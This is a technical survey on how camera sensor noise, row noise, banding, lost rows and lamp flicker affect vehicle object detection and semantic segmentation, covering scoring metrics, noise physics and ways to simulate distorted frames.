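# Robustness of object detection and semantic segmentation to camera noise and banding in driving scenes

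## How a vehicle camera forms an image, and how detection and segmentation are scored

Cars with driver-assistance or self-driving functions use cameras to find other vehicles, people and the road surface. A neural network processes each frame and returns either boxes around objects (object detection) or a label for every pixel (semantic segmentation). Researchers mostly train and score these networks on undamaged frames, but the camera itself can introduce errors. Pixel values contain random error (noise), visible stripes can run across the picture (banding), and whole rows of pixels can be lost on the way to the processor. These are sensor-level distortions, which are changes to the image that arise inside the camera, between the light reaching the sensor and the finished frame. Robustness testing measures how far a network's score falls when a distortion is present.

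Interpreting such a test requires some knowledge of the camera, because how image damage looks depends on where in the camera it arises. It also requires some knowledge of the scores, because a few of them barely change when a network gets worse.

### From light to finished frame

Light from the scene passes through the lens and lands on the image sensor, a grid of light-sensitive elements, often millions of them. Each element builds up electric charge in proportion to the light that hits it. The charge doesn't indicate the light's colour, so manufacturers lay a mosaic of tiny colour filters over the grid. The usual mosaic is the Bayer pattern, which repeats a cell of 2×2 pixels: one red, one blue and two green. Where the image of a red tail light falls on the sensor, the pixels behind red filters record large values and their neighbours record small ones. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues,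 2024), a survey of the vehicle camera pipeline, lists automotive variants of this pattern such as RCCC and RCCB, where C stands for a clear pixel that isn't tied to one colour. A distortion recipe written for red, green and blue cells would need changes to fit those sensors.

The sensor commonly uses a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the grid one after another and reads out one row while the next is still collecting light (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*). The top and bottom of a frame therefore show slightly different moments, and anything that changes faster than the frame is captured, such as a flickering lamp, affects only some rows. This is one reason camera damage so often appears as horizontal stripes.

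A converter then turns each charge into a number, producing a raw image with one colour measured at each pixel. Many sensors also process this image on the chip. Kühr and colleagues mention replacing defective pixels, cropping, tone mapping and simple noise removal. Vehicle sensors often merge several captures of the same scene to cope with very bright and very dark areas in one frame. The chip sends the numbers to the processor as a serial stream.

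Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of damage on this last stretch: corrupted pixel values, which leave noisy dots, and lost rows, which leave strips of wrong colour. The strips appear because rows in the Bayer pattern alternate between red-green and green-blue. When one row is lost, every row below it moves up one place, and the processor interprets its values using the wrong colour filters. If a second row is lost further down, the rows below it line up with the pattern again and the false colours stop there.

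The image signal processor (ISP) turns the raw image into a finished frame. According to *Computer vision in automated parking systems* (2021), it can sit in the sensor, in a companion chip or in the vehicle's main processor. Its location determines whether testers can access the raw image. The ISP's central step is demosaicing, which fills in the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours. For example, if a pixel behind a red filter has four green neighbours with values 40, 44, 38 and 42, the simplest method averages them to give the pixel a green value of 41. If noise raises the first neighbour from 40 to 240, the estimate jumps to 91. The same error affects the other pixels that use that neighbour, so one bad value in the raw image becomes a small coloured blotch. Real demosaicing methods are more complex than a plain average, but they all use neighbouring pixels.

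The remaining steps are noise reduction, colour correction, a cut in the number of bits per pixel and often compression. Their order varies. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes a conventional chain that removes noise after demosaicing, while *RAW-Adapter* (2025) puts noise reduction first. Two cameras with equally noisy sensors can thus give the same network quite different frames. Engineers tuned the ISP's traditional steps to please the human eye, and *FreqAdapt* (2026) argues that running them in sequence accumulates errors and loses information that a vision network could have used. A frame that looks clean to a person may therefore not be the best input for a detector.

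### What the networks return

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score. Many older designs produce overlapping boxes and then discard the duplicates. According to *ILLRAW* (2026), the newer transformer-based detectors skip that step by predicting the set of objects directly. Both kinds are scored the same way.

A semantic segmentation model gives every pixel a class, such as road, sky, car or person. It does not separate one object from the next, so two parked cars that overlap in the picture form one "car" region.

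Drivable-area segmentation is narrower than full semantic segmentation, but not necessarily easier. The model marks only the road on which the vehicle may drive. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 100,000 driving videos from the United States, splits this area in two. The directly drivable part is where the driver is now and has priority, and the alternatively drivable part is a lane the driver could move into. The two look the same, so a model has to tell them apart using the other vehicles and the layout of the scene. Full segmentation in the same collection uses 40 classes, on frames from 10,000 of the videos, and mostly involves identifying what a surface is rather than who has priority on it. In a noisy frame, a model could still recognize road but lose the cues that distinguish its own lane from the next one, so a score on one task can't stand in for a score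 on the other.

### Scoring boxes

The basic quantity is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by prediction and truth divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the true box around a car is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector draws a same-sized box 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67.

A tester sets a threshold, often 0.5, and a box of the right class that reaches it counts as a true positive (TP). A box that misses the threshold, or that duplicates an object already found, is a false positive (FP). An object without a matching box is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

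- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the detector's boxes that are right;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the real objects that it found.

With ten real cars and eight boxes, six of them right, precision is 0.75 and recall 0.6. Accepting boxes of lower confidence usually raises recall and costs precision. Average precision (AP) covers the whole trade-off for one class. The tester sorts the boxes by confidence, works down the list, notes precision and recall at each step, and takes the area under the resulting curve:

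AP = Σ (Rₙ₊₁ − Rₙ) × P(Rₙ₊₁)

Here R is recall, and P(R) is the highest precision reached at that recall or any higher one.

Noise can lower AP even if the detector finds the same cars in the same places, because AP also depends on how the boxes rank by confidence. Suppose a frame has three real cars and the detector outputs four boxes, which are right, wrong, right and right from most to least confident. Precision is 1 when the first car is found, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. AP uses the highest precision at each recall level or any higher one, which raises the middle value to 3/4, so AP is (1 + 0.75 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.83. If noise leaves all four boxes where they were but makes the detector most confident about the wrong one, AP drops to 0.75.

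Averaging AP over classes gives mean average precision, and mAP50 is that average at an IoU threshold of 0.5. A stricter version, from the COCO image benchmark, also averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. As *DART* (2024) points out, it can never exceed the score at 0.5, since raising the threshold can only turn correct boxes into incorrect ones. The car box, with an IoU of 0.67, passes four of the ten thresholds. If a distortion pushes the box another 10 pixels to the right, the IoU falls to 0.54 and the box passes only one threshold, but mAP50 does not change.

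The difference between two detectors can depend heavily on which score is used. *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*, by Padilla, Netto and da Silva, reproduces published COCO results in which the detectors YOLO v3 and RetinaNet score 57.9 and 59.1 at the 0.5 threshold, but 33.0 and 39.1 when averaged over the ten thresholds.

Even at a single threshold, AP depends on how it is calculated. For one set of 24 detected boxes and 15 real objects, Padilla and colleagues get an AP of 26.84% when they sample the precision-recall curve at 11 recall values, but 24.56% when they use every point. Tied confidence scores can also change the result, depending on which box the software lists first. A mild distortion might also change AP by about two points, so clean and distorted frames need to be scored with the same code.

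AP also doesn't indicate where to set the confidence threshold, a weakness that *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) criticises. A vehicle needs a threshold to decide which detections to act on. If noise lowers every confidence score by the same amount, the ranking and AP stay the same, but a car that ignores everything below 0.8 may lose half its detections.

### Scoring regions

For segmentation, the same ratio applies to pixels: IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN). Suppose 1,000 pixels show road and the model marks 900 as road, of which 800 are correct. That gives 800 true positives (TP), 100 false positives (FP) and 200 false negatives (FN). The IoU is 800 / 1,100 = 0.73. In the same frame, a person covers 50 pixels and the model marks 30, of which 25 are correct, so the IoU is 25 / 55 = 0.45. The mean over the two classes, mIoU, is 0.59.

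*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), which introduced a widely used set of labelled street scenes from German cities, counts these pixels over the whole test set and leaves out pixels labelled void. It also warns that the measure is biased toward objects that cover a large area of the image. One pedestrian close to the camera can cover more pixels than a dozen far away, so a distortion that makes a model miss the distant ones may barely lower the score for "person". To address this, the benchmark added a second score that weights pixels by the size of the object they belong to.

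### What robustness means, and what it leaves out

The test itself is simple. Take a model trained on ordinary frames, score it on a set of test frames, distort those same frames, and score it again. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, followed this plan: they altered images from KITTI, an established driving dataset, to imitate camera failures in 130 configurations, and compared the AP of six object detectors with their AP on the originals. The traffic, the light and the true boxes stay the same, so the distortion accounts for the difference. (Summary scores that pool many distortions build on the same comparison.)

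Comparing scores on frames taken at different times of day does not isolate the effect of camera noise, because headlights, shadows, traffic and contrast also change. Yu and colleagues trained a detector on 30,000 daytime frames and measured an AP of 30.6 on daytime frames and 23.6 on frames from other hours. When they trained on a random mix of frames instead, the gap narrowed, with an AP of 29.5 by day and 26.0 at other hours.

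Rain, fog and darkness belong to the scene rather than the camera. Safety engineers make a similar distinction, which *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) ties to two standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the conditions. Banding, a hardware fault, and incomplete noise reduction, a software fault, fall under ISO 26262, and bad weather falls under ISO 21448. Ceccarelli and Secci class raindrops on the lens as a lens failure, but the drops change the light before it reaches the sensor, so they are not a sensor-level distortion.

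The two kinds of problem often occur together. A dark scene sends fewer photons to the sensor. Vehicle systems commonly use the finished image to adjust exposure and gain, as Kühr and colleagues explain, and higher gain amplifies the noise along with the signal. The ISP may then smooth the image more, because noise reduction depends closely on exposure time and sensitivity setting, according to *RAW-Adapter*. Possenti and colleagues put faults that interact in a separate class, such as a cracked camera lens that lets in moisture. Night frames labelled "clean" therefore already contain noise that the ISP has processed, and testers add synthetic noise on top of it.

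### What a tester has to choose

Measuring how much camera noise and banding reduce a particular model's accuracy requires several decisions, each of which can introduce a different kind of error.

- Which distortion. Stripes from different causes can look alike to a person and still differ in width, colour and movement, so a result for one kind may not hold for another.
- Where to insert it. Noise painted onto a finished frame never goes through demosaicing or noise reduction, and the network sees a pattern that no real camera would deliver.
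- How strong to make it. A noise setting in a script means little unless it corresponds to something measurable on a camera. *Computer vision in automated parking systems* complained in 2021 that sensor makers measured noise in non-standard ways. IEEE (2025) has since published a standard for automotive image quality, with baseline test methods and with noise, flicker and dynamic range among its subjects.
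- Which score to report. As with the shifted car box, mAP50 can stay put while localisation gets worse, and mIoU can hide the loss of small objects.
- Which driving conditions to compare. Night and day start from different clean scores, which makes a fall of five points hard to compare between them.

A lower AP does not show how dangerous a detector's errors are on the road. Missing a parked car across the junction can reduce AP as much as missing a pedestrian ten metres ahead.

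## Choosing which noise and banding to test

Every frame contains some noise, but dead pixels, lost rows and flickering lamps affect only some cameras or frames. A test needs examples of both. A short calculation of the noise in a single pixel is a good place to start, because it gives noise settings that correspond to real light levels.

### The noise in one pixel

During an exposure, a pixel converts incoming photons into electrons, and the sensor measures their total charge. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects N electrons on average, the count in any one exposure typically differs from N by about √N, the standard deviation of a Poisson distribution. This photon noise comes from the light, so a better sensor can't remove it.

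Measuring the charge adds a second error called read noise, with a standard deviation of r electrons. The two errors are independent, so their variances add to N + r², and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is:

SNR = N / √(N + r²)

For a sensor with r = 2, a daytime pixel that collects 10,000 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 10,000 / √10,004, or about 100. A night pixel that collects 20 electrons has a ratio of 20 / √24, or about 4.1. Photon noise makes up 20 of the 24 units of variance in the night pixel, so eliminating read noise would raise the ratio only to about 4.5. Read noise exceeds photon noise only when a pixel collects fewer than r² = 4 electrons.

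The night pixel has much less noise than the daytime one (4.9 electrons against 100). It looks worse because the camera amplifies a dark frame to make it usable. If the camera amplifies both signals to grey level 100 on a 0 to 255 scale, the daytime noise is 1 grey level and the night noise is about 24, before any noise reduction.

Doubling the exposure time gives the night pixel 40 electrons and raises its signal-to-noise ratio to 6.0. However, Deegan and Jones note in *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications* that a longer exposure also increases the risk of motion blur and overexposure. If a cyclist's image moves across the sensor at 500 pixels per second, a 10-millisecond exposure smears it over 5 pixels and a 20-millisecond exposure smears it over 10. A night test that uses very noisy but sharp frames therefore represents only one possible compromise between noise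 and blur.

### Heat, sensor defects and rounding

Heat also frees electrons inside a pixel, even in complete darkness. By a common rule of thumb, this dark current doubles about every 7 °C, though the figure varies between sensors. If a pixel gathers 1 such electron per exposure at 25 °C, it gathers about 32 at 60 °C, after five doublings. The camera can estimate the average number of dark electrons and subtract it. Zhang and colleagues explain that many sensors have covered pixels for this purpose, identical to the others but shielded from light. Subtraction leaves the random variation, which adds D, this average, to the variance. At 60 °C, the night pixel's signal-to-noise ratio drops from 4.1 to 20 / √56, or 2.7, while the daytime pixel's ratio barely changes.

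One pixel may also read slightly higher than another or respond slightly more strongly to light. These differences, called fixed-pattern noise, stay the same from frame to frame, so averaging video frames doesn't reduce them. Differences in response matter most in bright light. If they have a standard deviation of 1%, they add 100 electrons of error to a signal of 10,000 electrons, which is as much as the photon noise, but only 0.2 electrons to a signal of 20. Cameras correct for part of the fixed-pattern noise.

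A dead pixel returns the same value regardless of the light, and a hot pixel has such a strong dark current that it shows up as a bright dot. Coelho Silva Meneses (2022), in *What Creates Noticeable Defects on Digital Imagers?*, describes hot pixels as permanent defects that build up over a camera's life, and argues against the belief that a few of them do little harm. The damage grows as pixels shrink and sensitivity rises. A model that does well on a new camera could therefore do worse on the same camera years later, particularly if the sensor corrects only defects listed at the factory.

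Rounding the measured charge to a whole number adds quantisation error. If one step corresponds to q electrons, the error has a standard deviation of q / √12. For a sensor whose pixels hold at most 10,000 electrons, 12 bits (4,096 levels) give a step of 2.4 electrons and an error of 0.7 electrons, which is small next to the read noise. With 8 bits in equal steps, one step would be 39 electrons, and the night pixel's entire signal would fall between level 0 and level 1. Cameras usually avoid this by brightening the dark tones before they reduce the number of bits.

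Putting the terms together, with g for the pixel-to-pixel difference in response, gives:

SNR = N / √(N + D + r² + q²/12 + (gN)²)

For the hot sensor above, the ratio is 2.7 at night and 71 by day. Photon noise and heat account for nearly all of the night figure, while photon noise and differences between pixels account for nearly all of the daytime figure. The differences between pixels form a pattern that doesn't change over time, so a video test has to keep that pattern fixed while the other noise changes from frame to frame.

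### Noise that a whole row shares

The formula treats each pixel separately, but some errors affect many pixels at once. A sensor typically reads all the pixels in a row together, against a shared reference voltage. If that voltage fluctuates, the whole row comes out slightly too bright or too dark. Column noise shifts whole columns in the same way, and the pattern often stays the same from frame to frame because many sensors have a separate converter for each column.

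Averaging reduces row noise less than it reduces independent noise. In an 8×8 block of pixels, independent noise has 64 separate values, so the error of the block's average is √64 = 8 times smaller than that of one pixel. Row noise has only eight values in the block, one per row, so the error of the average is only √8 ≈ 2.8 times smaller.

Averaging over an area can make weak row noise the main error, even if the row noise has a standard deviation of only 1 grey level and the independent noise has a standard deviation of 4.

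| Size of averaged block | Independent noise left | Row noise left |
|---|---|---|
| single pixel | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 8×8 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 16×16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 32×32 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Averaging along a row doesn't reduce row noise, because every pixel in the row has the same offset. Row noise is therefore most likely to imitate or hide long horizontal edges, such as a kerb seen from the side or the lower edge of a truck.

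A neural network does more than average pixels, so these figures can't predict how much accuracy it will lose. But networks combine information over larger and larger areas, and training on ordinary photographs may expose them to few errors that line up along rows. A tester has to measure whether row noise reduces a given model's accuracy more than independent noise of the same strength.

Measuring a camera's row noise is fairly easy. The tester covers the lens, records a frame and averages each row. Averaging 1,920 pixels reduces noise that is independent between pixels by a factor of about 44, so most of the remaining difference between row averages is row noise. Repeating this over several frames separates the fixed row offsets from those that change between frames.

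### Four different things called banding

Engineers use the word "banding" for at least four effects. They have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Effect | Cause | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Row or column noise | Small errors in the circuits that read the sensor | Thin, faint streaks across the full width or height, clearest in dark areas |
| Lamp flicker | A light source that varies while the shutter moves down the frame | Broad, soft bright and dark bands, or a lamp that looks unlit |
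| Colour strips | Lost rows of raw pixel data | Sharp-edged horizontal strips of false colour |
| Tone steps | Too few brightness levels | Contour lines in smooth areas such as sky, following the scene and not the sensor's rows |

Covering the lens helps to tell the types of banding apart, because row noise remains in a black frame while lamp flicker and tone steps disappear. Colour strips are hard to see in the dark because there is little colour to distort, so testing for them requires a brightly coloured scene.

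Lamp flicker involves both the scene and the camera, because the lamp changes the light and the rolling shutter turns that change into stripes. A sensor that exposed all its rows at once would record an evenly lighter or darker frame. Many lamps on a 50 Hz mains supply brighten and dim 100 times a second. If the shutter takes 20 milliseconds to move down 1,000 rows, the frame contains two full cycles, each 500 rows high. At 30 frames per second, 3⅓ cycles pass between frames, so the bands appear to move. On a 60 Hz supply, exactly four cycles pass and the bands stay still. An exposure of 10 milliseconds removes the stripes under the 50 Hz lamps, because each row then collects light over one whole cycle.

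For driving, a flickering LED that the camera sees directly is probably worse than bands across the road. Suppose a traffic light switches on for 1 millisecond in every 10 and the camera, in bright sun, exposes each row for 1 millisecond. The exposure overlaps the pulse in only about 20% of frames. In the other 80%, the light looks switched off, so the image contains no light for a detector to find. These numbers are illustrative, and a real test should start from measured values for the lamps and the camera. Kühr and colleagues list LED flicker mitigation among the steps that can run on the sensor chip. Testers can use IEEE's automotive image-quality standard, P2020, to state how strong the flicker is.

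Colour strips depend on how many rows go missing and where. If two neighbouring rows disappear together, the rows below move up by two and still match the filters, so the colours stay correct and the picture only has a small jump. The number of lost rows is therefore a poor measure of how bad the frame looks, and severity levels should specify the number and height of the strips instead.

Coloured stripes can also occur without lost data. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe see-through bands of red, green and blue. The purple stripes in earlier work require lost packets of data, but these bands appeared in frames with no packet loss. The researchers consider it highly likely that the interference acts on the pixels themselves. A check for missing data would catch lost rows but not the rainbow bands,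 and a model's score on one may not predict its score on the other.

Tone steps are easiest to see in slow gradients. If an evening sky brightens by 16 grey levels over 800 rows, an 8-bit image has a new level every 50 rows, which few people would notice. With 6 bits, each step is four levels high and 200 rows tall, so the sky has visible edges. Noise hides these edges by randomly pushing pixels near a boundary to either side, and adding noise for this purpose is called dithering. Tone steps can therefore become more visible if the camera applies strong noise reduction just before it reduces the number of bits.

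Confusing these effects leads to practical mistakes. Ceccarelli and Secci define banding as parallel lines that arise in the image sensor and stand out in dark areas, which fits row and column noise. But they suggest reducing it with dithering, which is a remedy for visible steps between tones. Dithering would add more noise without removing an offset that the readout circuit has added to a row.

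### How existing fault lists treat noise and banding

Published lists of camera faults can help a tester avoid overlooking a fault. However, these lists cover all kinds of damage, from cracked lenses to ice, and noise and banding are a small part of each.

Ceccarelli and Secci built theirs with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method in which engineers go through a product part by part and ask how each part could fail, why, and with what effect. They divided the camera into the lens, body, Bayer filter, image sensor and ISP, and arrived at 26 failures. Four belong to noise and banding:

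- banding, in the image sensor;
- dead pixels, in the image sensor;
- bright lines, in the image sensor, which they attribute to damage from the laser of a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with light);
- missing or incomplete noise reduction, in the ISP.

Every working sensor produces noise in the raw image, so the last entry counts as a failure only when the ISP doesn't remove that noise. A tester who included only failures would miss the noise in an ordinary night frame, where every part works as designed and the signal-to-noise ratio is still only 4.

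FMEA normally ends by ranking failures by probability and seriousness. Ceccarelli and Secci could not do this credibly because there were no reference data, so they used experiments to judge the effects. Their 130 configurations are unevenly distributed, with 36 images of dirt and 25 levels of blur, but only ten configurations for noise, six for dead pixels and two for banding. They left out bright lines, which they considered very rare. An average over all 130 would mainly reflect the effects of dirty and blurred lenses.

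The two banding configurations each overlay a fixed picture of dark stripes on the frame. The detectors tolerated both well, but that doesn't establish that they would tolerate row noise that changes in every frame, let alone colour strips. The noise configurations add Gaussian values with standard deviations from 0.2 to 5, and the paper describes the top setting as excessive disturbance. If these are grey levels on a scale of 0 to 255, the top setting is only about a fifth of the noise in the night pixel above, though noise reduction would narrow that gap in a finished frame.

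In *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2022) used a framework adapted from earlier work on lidar to identify and classify 30 "noise factors", a term closer in meaning to "disturbances" than to random pixel error. They modelled two of these, an obstructed view and distortion by the windscreen, so their measurements don't show how much sensor noise or banding reduces performance. Their main result was that applying both factors at once caused a loss in performance that was not simply the sum of the two separate losses. A tester therefore can't assume that separate scores for noise and for banding will predict the score for a frame with both.

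Possenti and colleagues sort faults into five groups by origin and released software that imitates them. Of its 41 camera routines, 15 imitate hardware faults, 13 environmental faults, 4 calibration faults, 6 software faults and 3 synergistic faults, meaning faults that interact. Most routines have four severity levels, from mild to extreme. Judging by their names, five of the 41 concern noise or banding directly: readout banding, bright lines and dead pixels under hardware, and incomplete noise reduction and data loss under software. None of the 41 imitates lamp flicker or tone steps.

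The toolkit has a useful feature for video. It keeps the same random pattern through a series of frames when the fault is permanent, such as a crack, and draws a new one for each frame when the fault is transient. It also records the settings and random seeds, so another team can recreate a damaged frame exactly. Three limits affect its use for noise and banding:

- It works on finished colour images. Removing a row from such an image doesn't put the rows below out of step with the colour filters, so the data-loss routine is no substitute for colour strips.
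- It applies at most one fault to each frame. The three routines for interacting faults don't involve noise or banding, so the combined case that Li and colleagues warn about needs extra code.
- Its severity presets don't rest on measurements of damaged cameras. Possenti and colleagues advise treating results as evidence of sensitivity and not as safety figures. They also drew dead pixels as small clusters to keep them visible, although real ones are typically isolated.

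Neither of the two lists with named entries gives a probability for each fault. In a paper on functional safety, the image-sensor maker onsemi lists cosmic radiation, electromigration (the gradual shifting of metal in a chip's wiring) and early failure among the causes of semiconductor faults. These causes make faults plausible but don't show how often a camera in use drops a row or develops streaks. Until someone publishes such rates, testers can choose distortions for their variety and likely effect, but not for how common they are. Laboratory methods may at least help with severity. TechWorks' *Report on noise factor analysis* (2026) covers existing test standards for automotive cameras and new laboratory methods for testing noise factors.

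### A short test list

A workable list has six entries.

1. Photon and read noise together, added to the raw image. Every frame has this noise, and the formula ties it to light. Settings of 10,000, 200 and 20 electrons with r = 2 give ratios of about 100, 14 and 4, which run from daylight to a dark street.
2. Row noise on top of that, at a strength measured with the lens covered. Without a camera to measure, a quarter of the pixel noise and an equal amount are reasonable trial values. This entry shows whether a model depends on errors averaging out.
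3. Dead and hot pixels, isolated and in fixed positions. They represent ageing, and on video they reveal whether a model starts to detect an object in a spot that never changes.
4. Colour strips, described by their number and height. They change colour over large areas and shift part of the picture, which noise at any strength does not do.
5. Lamp flicker, for any system that reads traffic lights or brake lights, or that drives under street lamps or in tunnels. It requires video or a simulation of the lamp's timing, because a finished frame contains no record of when the light was on.
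6. One combined condition, with night-level noise, row noise and colour strips in the same frames. Interference can produce noisy dots and colour strips together, as Zhang and colleagues show, and the cost of a combination can differ from the sum of its parts.

Tone steps are a lower priority for testing unless the camera greatly reduces bit depth or compresses its frames heavily. They mostly affect smooth areas, where there are few objects to detect, though a segmentation model might mistake a step on an evenly lit road for a boundary.

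Plain Gaussian noise on finished frames is also worth running, mainly for comparison with older results. *The Impact of Noise and Brightness on Object Detection Methods* compares a sensor model that has only Poisson noise with one that adds Gaussian, speckle, salt-and-pepper and uniform noise, and varies the brightness of the frames. The second model is closer to a real sensor, since salt-and-pepper noise resembles defective pixels and uniform noise resembles rounding error. However, all five types of noise in their standard forms are independent from pixel to pixel, so none can substitute for row noise.

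### What a Gaussian-only test misses

The usual Gaussian test adds noise with the same standard deviation to every pixel of the finished frame. In a raw frame, real photon noise increases with brightness. A sunlit wall at 10,000 electrons has noise of about 100 electrons, while a shadow at 100 electrons has noise of about 10. A pedestrian in the shadow may therefore be easier or harder to detect in the Gaussian test than in a real frame, depending on how strongly the camera brightens dark tones.

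The test also leaves out the structure of the error. A frame with independent noise of 10 grey levels has the same mean squared error as a frame with row noise of 10 grey levels, and so the same image-quality score on any measure based on that error. But averaging over an 8×8 block reduces the independent noise to 1.25 levels and the row noise only to 3.5, so a model could pass on the first frame and fail on the second. Noise added after demosaicing also lacks the coloured blotches of a real frame.

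Gaussian noise is an even poorer substitute for lost rows and flicker. Raising its standard deviation makes a red traffic light grainier, but at moderate levels the light stays red and in the same place. A colour strip can change the light's colour, and flicker can make it appear unlit in a frame.

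## Making distorted frames and checking them against real ones

A tester can produce the frames on a test list in three ways: by photographing scenes with a camera that is actually disturbed or short of light, by distorting the raw image in software before the ISP processes it, or by editing the finished image.

| Route | Cost | Realism | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with a disturbed camera | High, since every frame needs its own exposure | Highest, but only for that camera | Low: the tester can't place a strip or repeat a moving scene |
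| Simulate on the raw image | Low per frame, but needs raw images with labels | Good if the noise and the ISP match a real camera | High |
| Edit the finished image | Lowest, and works on any dataset | Weakest, because the distortion skips the ISP | High |

In *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) timed two of these methods. Taking one disturbed photograph took 96 seconds on average, and simulating one from a raw image took 0.49 seconds. At those speeds, 10,000 frames would take about 11 days of non-stop photography or 82 minutes of computing.

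Raw images are in short supply for the raw route. The driving videos in BDD100K are already processed. *RAW-Bench*, the set of distorted raw images that accompanies *RAW-Adapter*, starts from 4,259 photographs for detection and 1,153 for segmentation, all taken with an ordinary camera and a phone.

Controlled distortion is most useful for conditions that are rare in real photographs. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (Pais, Faccio and colleagues, 2026) tested a person detector on real raw photographs and found about the same performance at every light level. But fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people in the photographs averaged under 100 electrons per pixel, so the test revealed little about performance in real darkness. The researchers then darkened images of 500 well-lit people to a series of chosen levels. The detector's mean average precision fell from 30% at 1,000 electrons per pixel to 10%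 or less at 10. They did not raise the gain in that series, so the frames were darker as well as noisier.

### Darkening a frame realistically

Dividing every pixel value by a constant darkens a frame but leaves far too little noise, so the simulation has to add more. The daytime pixel from the previous section has 10,000 electrons and a photon noise of 100. Dividing by 500 gives 20 electrons with a noise of 0.2, whereas a pixel that really collects 20 electrons has a photon noise of about 4.5.

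The order of operations matters too, because gain amplifies only the noise added before it. *RawVLA* (2026), a study of cameras on robot arms, darkens the raw image, adds noise, and then applies gain to restore the brightness.

Pais and colleagues tested their method against real dark photographs. They paired 500 well-lit people with 500 people of similar size in the dark photographs, darkened the well-lit images to match, and scored the detector on both sets, repeating the test three times with different people. Scores on frames with matched noise were closer to the real scores than scores on frames that were only dimmed. For some measures, including mean average precision, the error bars for real and simulated frames overlapped only when the noise was matched. At an IoU threshold of 0.8 they didn't overlap with either method, possibly because annotators draw less accurate boxes on dark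 photographs. The bars show one standard deviation over three runs, so the overlap is weak evidence that the simulated frames match the real ones.

### What the ISP does to noise

Noise in a raw image is mostly independent from pixel to pixel, but the camera changes it in several ways before a network receives the frame. The steps below follow one common order, and the numbers are illustrative.

1. White balance multiplies the red and blue values, because the sensor doesn't respond equally to the three colours. With green fixed at 1, typical gains might be 2 for red and 1.6 for blue. The noise in red then doubles and the noise in blue grows by 60%.
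2. Demosaicing by simple averaging halves the noise in a green value that comes from four neighbours. Because nearby pixels share some of those neighbours, their errors are no longer independent.
3. Noise reduction smooths the frame. Averaging each 3×3 block cuts independent noise to a third. But the blocks around two adjacent pixels share six of their nine values, so the remaining errors have a correlation of about 0.67. Fine grain becomes soft blotches, and faint detail can disappear with it.
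4. Tone adjustment brightens the shadows. A common curve raises each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 1/2.2. Near 0.01 this curve multiplies small differences by 5.6, and near 0.5 it multiplies them by 0.66. Noise of 0.002 thus becomes 2.9 grey levels in the shadow but only 0.3 in the brighter area.
5. Resizing and compression change the noise again, as *Practical Blind Image Denoising via Swin-Conv-UNet and Data Synthesis* (2022) describes. Shrinking a frame averages its pixels, which again reduces independent noise more than row noise.

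Gaussian noise added to a finished frame does not go through this processing. It is equally strong in all three colour channels and independent between neighbouring pixels, so it looks like fine coloured grain.

Equal noise at every brightness is still a fair approximation of photon noise under a simple tone curve. Photon noise grows with brightness in the raw image, but tone adjustment amplifies dark tones more than bright ones, and the two effects nearly cancel. Suppose each pixel holds at most 10,000 electrons. A shadow at 100 electrons has a photon noise of 10 electrons, which the curve above turns into 1.4 grey levels. A bright surface at 5,000 electrons has a noise of 71 electrons, which becomes 1.2 grey levels. The approximation is worse in very dark areas, where read noise dominates, and in cameras that adjust tones differently in different parts of the frame.

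### Rebuilding a raw image from a finished one

If only processed frames are available, a tester can estimate the raw image, distort it, and process it again. *Instance Segmentation in the Dark* (2023) reverses tone mapping, gamma, colour correction, white balance and demosaicing, then adds photon, read, banding and quantisation noise. *Practical Blind Image Denoising* also runs the noisy raw image through a simulated image signal processor (ISP), which makes the noise correlated.

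*LiteKD-Net* (2026) reverses only the tone curve, by raising each value to the power 2.2, and adds the noise to the three-colour image. It also mixes a little of each pixel's value into the pixels next to it, to imitate the correlation between neighbours. This method is easier to program, but it only approximates a real ISP.

A finished frame lacks some of the information that these methods need. A white pixel at level 255 could have received any amount of light above the limit. *Self-supervision versus synthetic datasets* (2022) points out that white-balance gains are hard to reverse because they differ between images. It also adds random values of up to half a level to each pixel to soften the steps in 8-bit frames.

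Zhang and colleagues used a conversion tool whose developers reported a structural similarity (SSIM, which is 1 for identical images) above 0.99 between the original frames and frames converted to raw and back. But the raw image could still be wrong, because the second conversion can reverse an error made by the first. A stricter check is to compare the simulated noise with a real sensor's, as *Hybrid Event Frame Sensors* (2025) does using the noise variance of individual pixels.

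A tester who has no camera to measure can try a wide range of settings. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) draws random strengths for photon noise, read noise and row-wise banding, uniformly on a logarithmic scale. It also simulates black-level error, which occurs when a camera subtracts the wrong value for black. If every raw pixel ends up 2 units too high, the gains above make the error 4 units in red, 2 in green and 3.2 in blue, so the shadows look slightly purple.

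For independent noise, the whole recipe fits in one line:

y = x + n + q

Here x is the clean raw value on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise n has a mean of 0 and a variance of a + bx, where a comes from read noise and bx from photon noise. The rounding error q can be anything up to half a step in either direction, where one step is 1/2ᴮ for B bits.

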